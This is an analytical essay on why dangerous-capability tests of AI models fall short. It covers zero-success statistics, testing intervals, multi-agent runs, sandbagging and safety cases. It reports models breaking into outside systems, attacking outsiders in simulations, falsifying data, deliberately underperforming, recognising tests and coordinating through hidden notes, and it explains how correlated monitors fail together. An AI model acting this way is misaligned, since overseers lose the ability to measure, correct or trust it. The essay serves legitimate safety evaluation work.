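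METR's time horizon has the same problem even though it is measured in hours, because the hours measure the length of a task rather than an amount of ability. If they measured ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been larger than all the progress in AI before Opus 4.5. The same step looks far more ordinary on a scale that counts doublings.

People also choose tests that distinguish between current models, so a trend in scores partly reflects which tests they chose. If AI progress sped up while each new test covered a wider range of difficulty, an index could still rise at a steady rate.

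A threshold defined by an event, such as a model keeping a rented server running for 30 days while a team tries to take it back, needs no unit of measurement. But the result is only pass or fail, so testers can't tell how close a model that failed came to passing. They would need several easier events as alert thresholds, and would still have to guess how far apart those thresholds are.

### What zero successes can rule out

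If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it fails all n trials is (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of failing every trial in a 60-trial test. At the usual 95% confidence level, 60 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 5%.

A handy approximation for the highest rate that remains plausible is 3 divided by the number of trials:

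| Trials with no successes | Highest plausible rate | Successes at that rate in 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column matters because customers and staff may run a popular model millions of times, and for an ability such as escaping onto outside servers, one success might be enough.

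Apollo Research found a rare behaviour that a small test would probably have missed. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test with 60 runs would have had about a 90% chance of finding nothing. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. These results are strong evidence about this one task. They concern propensity, but the same arithmetic applies to a test of ability.

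More trials help only if they resemble the situations the model will meet. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that was off limits. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in a different simulation, also built around difficult hacking tasks, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

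OpenAI could have repeated its own test many times without discovering this. Having separate teams invent different situations works better than running one situation more often, although even many teams will miss some situations.

### The gap between tests

The earlier example of an alert threshold assumed a steady gain in points. If an ability doubles at a steady rate instead, the safety margin, or the factor by which the alert threshold must sit below the dangerous level, is

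2^(days between tests ÷ days per doubling)

Suppose the length of task that a model can complete doubles every 105 days, and a developer tests every six months, or about 182 days. Between tests, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(182/105), or about 3.3. If tasks of 100 hours were the dangerous level, the alert threshold would have to be about 30 hours. If the developer also needed 60 days to put safeguards in place, the factor would rise to about 4.9 and the alert threshold would fall to about 20 hours.

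| Time between tests | Margin if ability doubles every 105 days | Margin if it doubles every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| 12 months | 11 | 68 |

The calculation uses task length as a measure of ability, so it is only as good as that measure. It also depends on the doubling time. If a company set its margin for a doubling time of 105 days, and faster AI research cut that to 60, the margin would be much too small. Test results from the slower period would give little warning of the change.

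### Models at work before release

Many safety assessments coincide with a model's public release, but by then the model has already been running inside the company. In the Fortune article *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warned that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". The delay matters less for the risk that a model helps a novice make a weapon, because the novice usually has no access until release. But a model that can hack, take computing power or speed up research can do so before release.

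Testing can be the most dangerous moment. Developers often switch off safeguards to measure how well a model can hack, because refusals would hide much of what it can do. OpenAI did this in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual safety monitoring when they broke into three companies' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 records of tests and disclosed those three break-ins in July. The search had missed a set of records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

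Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, about six months before it learned that an early version had got into someone else's systems. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the model was very low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. That was reasonable on the evidence METR had, but the strength of such evidence depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for incidents. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

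Some developers now test models earlier. OpenAI requires new models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and then restricts their use for an initial period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered whole companies instead of individual releases. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for risks from misalignment, repeating such assessments periodically is much more promising than examining a single model at its public release. Periodic assessments can include models that a company never plans to release, but abilities can still grow between assessments.

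Making tests safer can also delay them. After agents in one of its tests acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its controls. OpenAI released Astra during the pause. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

### Many agents at once

Developers usually assign a capability level to one model, but they may run thousands of copies of it. The copies can divide up a task, share discoveries and succeed because so many of them try. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of escaping its test environment, a test with 60 separate runs has about a 94% chance of recording no escapes. If 1,200 copies each try once, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%, and a copy that can leave messages for the others can tell them how it got out.

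*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents worked together, though nobody had asked them to before the attack on Hugging Face. Gioino reports that they had been passing notes for months.

OpenAI has since begun to test for unplanned cooperation. In one test, an agent with an ordinary browsing task could find a message board that urged it to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

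This is a clear improvement, but OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measures covers contact between agents working for the same user, a behavior it had noticed in internal testing. A test with one agent and a board full of prepared messages also can't show what a thousand agents might work out together. Testers could run large groups under realistic conditions, though this would be much more expensive, or developers could limit where agents can leave messages for one another.

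### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

The problems described so far could all arise with a model that tries its best. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with because a model that hides an ability gets the same score as one that lacks it. OpenAI reported that Astra can sandbag undetected when instructed to. This weakens any argument that relies on a low score, because the developer can no longer assume that it would have noticed sandbagging.

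The evidence on remedies is mixed. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* summarises a study in which researchers built models to hide their abilities, then tried to bring those abilities out. Some of the remedies failed. Underperformance that nobody planned might be harder to detect than the kind in the study, or easier if the model reasoned openly about what it was doing.

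A model that sandbags only during tests must be able to recognise them. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had so little time.

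Awareness of being tested can distort results in both directions, because a model might behave well if it thinks someone is watching or badly if it thinks nothing is real. Astra often considered whether AISI's simulated environment was real, and sometimes spotted errors in it. If it attacked outsiders only when it had correctly worked out that they were simulated, its attacks would be much less worrying. But models also get this wrong. In Anthropic's four incidents, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

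The same ambiguity affects apparent improvements. In AISI's replays of its July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models attacked less because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested.

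Building tests from real work is a partial remedy. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. A second model, asked to pick the real version from each pair, chose the replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol.

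That comparison is reassuring only if models write down their suspicions. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that let people monitor models, including through their written reasoning, are weakening, some faster than expected.

### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

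The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do anything very dangerous. This argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, who uses it or whether its filters are switched on. When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will work. OpenAI was in this position when it released Astra.

Anthropic's August 2026 case about misalignment combines both kinds of argument. Its main claims include the following:

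- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in some contexts.
- Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one even if the unknown, pervasive kind exists.
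- Anthropic has considered enough of the possible routes to harm.

The strength of the case depends on what probabilities these words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 2% chance that a model has pervasive hidden misalignment and that the safeguards would not stop it from causing a catastrophe. If the figures are 1% and 80%, the chance is 0.2%. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities or more evaluation awareness than it believes.

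Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

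The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their conclusion of "low risk" is more worrying than it sounds, because it relies on limited capability, a reason that weakens with each stronger model. Anthropic had called the risk "very low" in February.

A safety case built on safeguards must show, among other things, that the safeguards are running wherever the model is, which a capability test never had to show. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users. Testing the filters themselves would not have exposed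 the gap, because they may have worked perfectly wherever they were on.

The developer must also show that the safeguards work against opponents, including the model itself, and that someone acts on a warning in time. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of its systems, a specialised monitor that could see all of Astra's work caught nearly every attempt. But the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.

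Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through 1 in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if the same trick defeats all three. Monitors that all rely on a model's written reasoning would tend to fail together if the model stopped writing it down.

A developer should also state when its safety case would no longer hold. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not say what the limit was when it released Astra, so outsiders could not tell how close Astra was to it.

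Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can verify such cases properly yet. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards. Companies can fairly reply that details of their monitoring could help attackers, but this doesn't justify withholding everything. A developer could publish how often its monitors missed planted sabotage without explaining how they missed it.

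### The worst problems for each ability

| Problem | Persuasion | Automated AI research | Acquiring compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Serious, since a campaign can train a model to persuade | Milder, since the developer wants the model's best work | Serious, above all for open-weight models |
| Saturation | Serious for short conversations | Severe | Serious for the early stages |
| Rare successes | Minor for mass campaigns, severe for one key target | Minor, since progress depends on many tasks | Severe |
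| Gap between tests | Moderate | Severe | Serious |
| Many agents | Moderate | Serious | Severe |
| Sandbagging | Serious | Partly checked by daily use | Severe |

The greatest obstacle to testing persuasion, which the table leaves out, is that researchers can't ethically test whether a model can talk someone into a disastrous act. Better elicitation and larger samples don't solve this, because they only improve measurements of other kinds of persuasion. A developer can find 10,000 people to discuss a policy with a model, but only a few of its employees could approve an unsafe release, and it needs to know whether the model could persuade any one of them.

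Automated AI research has the best natural check against sandbagging. A model that did poorly on research tests but well in its daily work would soon attract attention, and the company would probably replace one that did both badly, since it would be of little use. Subtle underperformance, such as doing worse only on safety research, would be much harder to notice. Timing is the larger problem, because successfully automating AI research shortens the doubling time on which every other safety margin depends.

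Acquiring compute lacks that check because little ordinary work requires a model to obtain servers without permission, so a developer might never see the ability outside a test. Testers also examine the steps separately. Even a low success rate on the full sequence is not very reassuring when thousands of agents can each try and one surviving copy may be enough.
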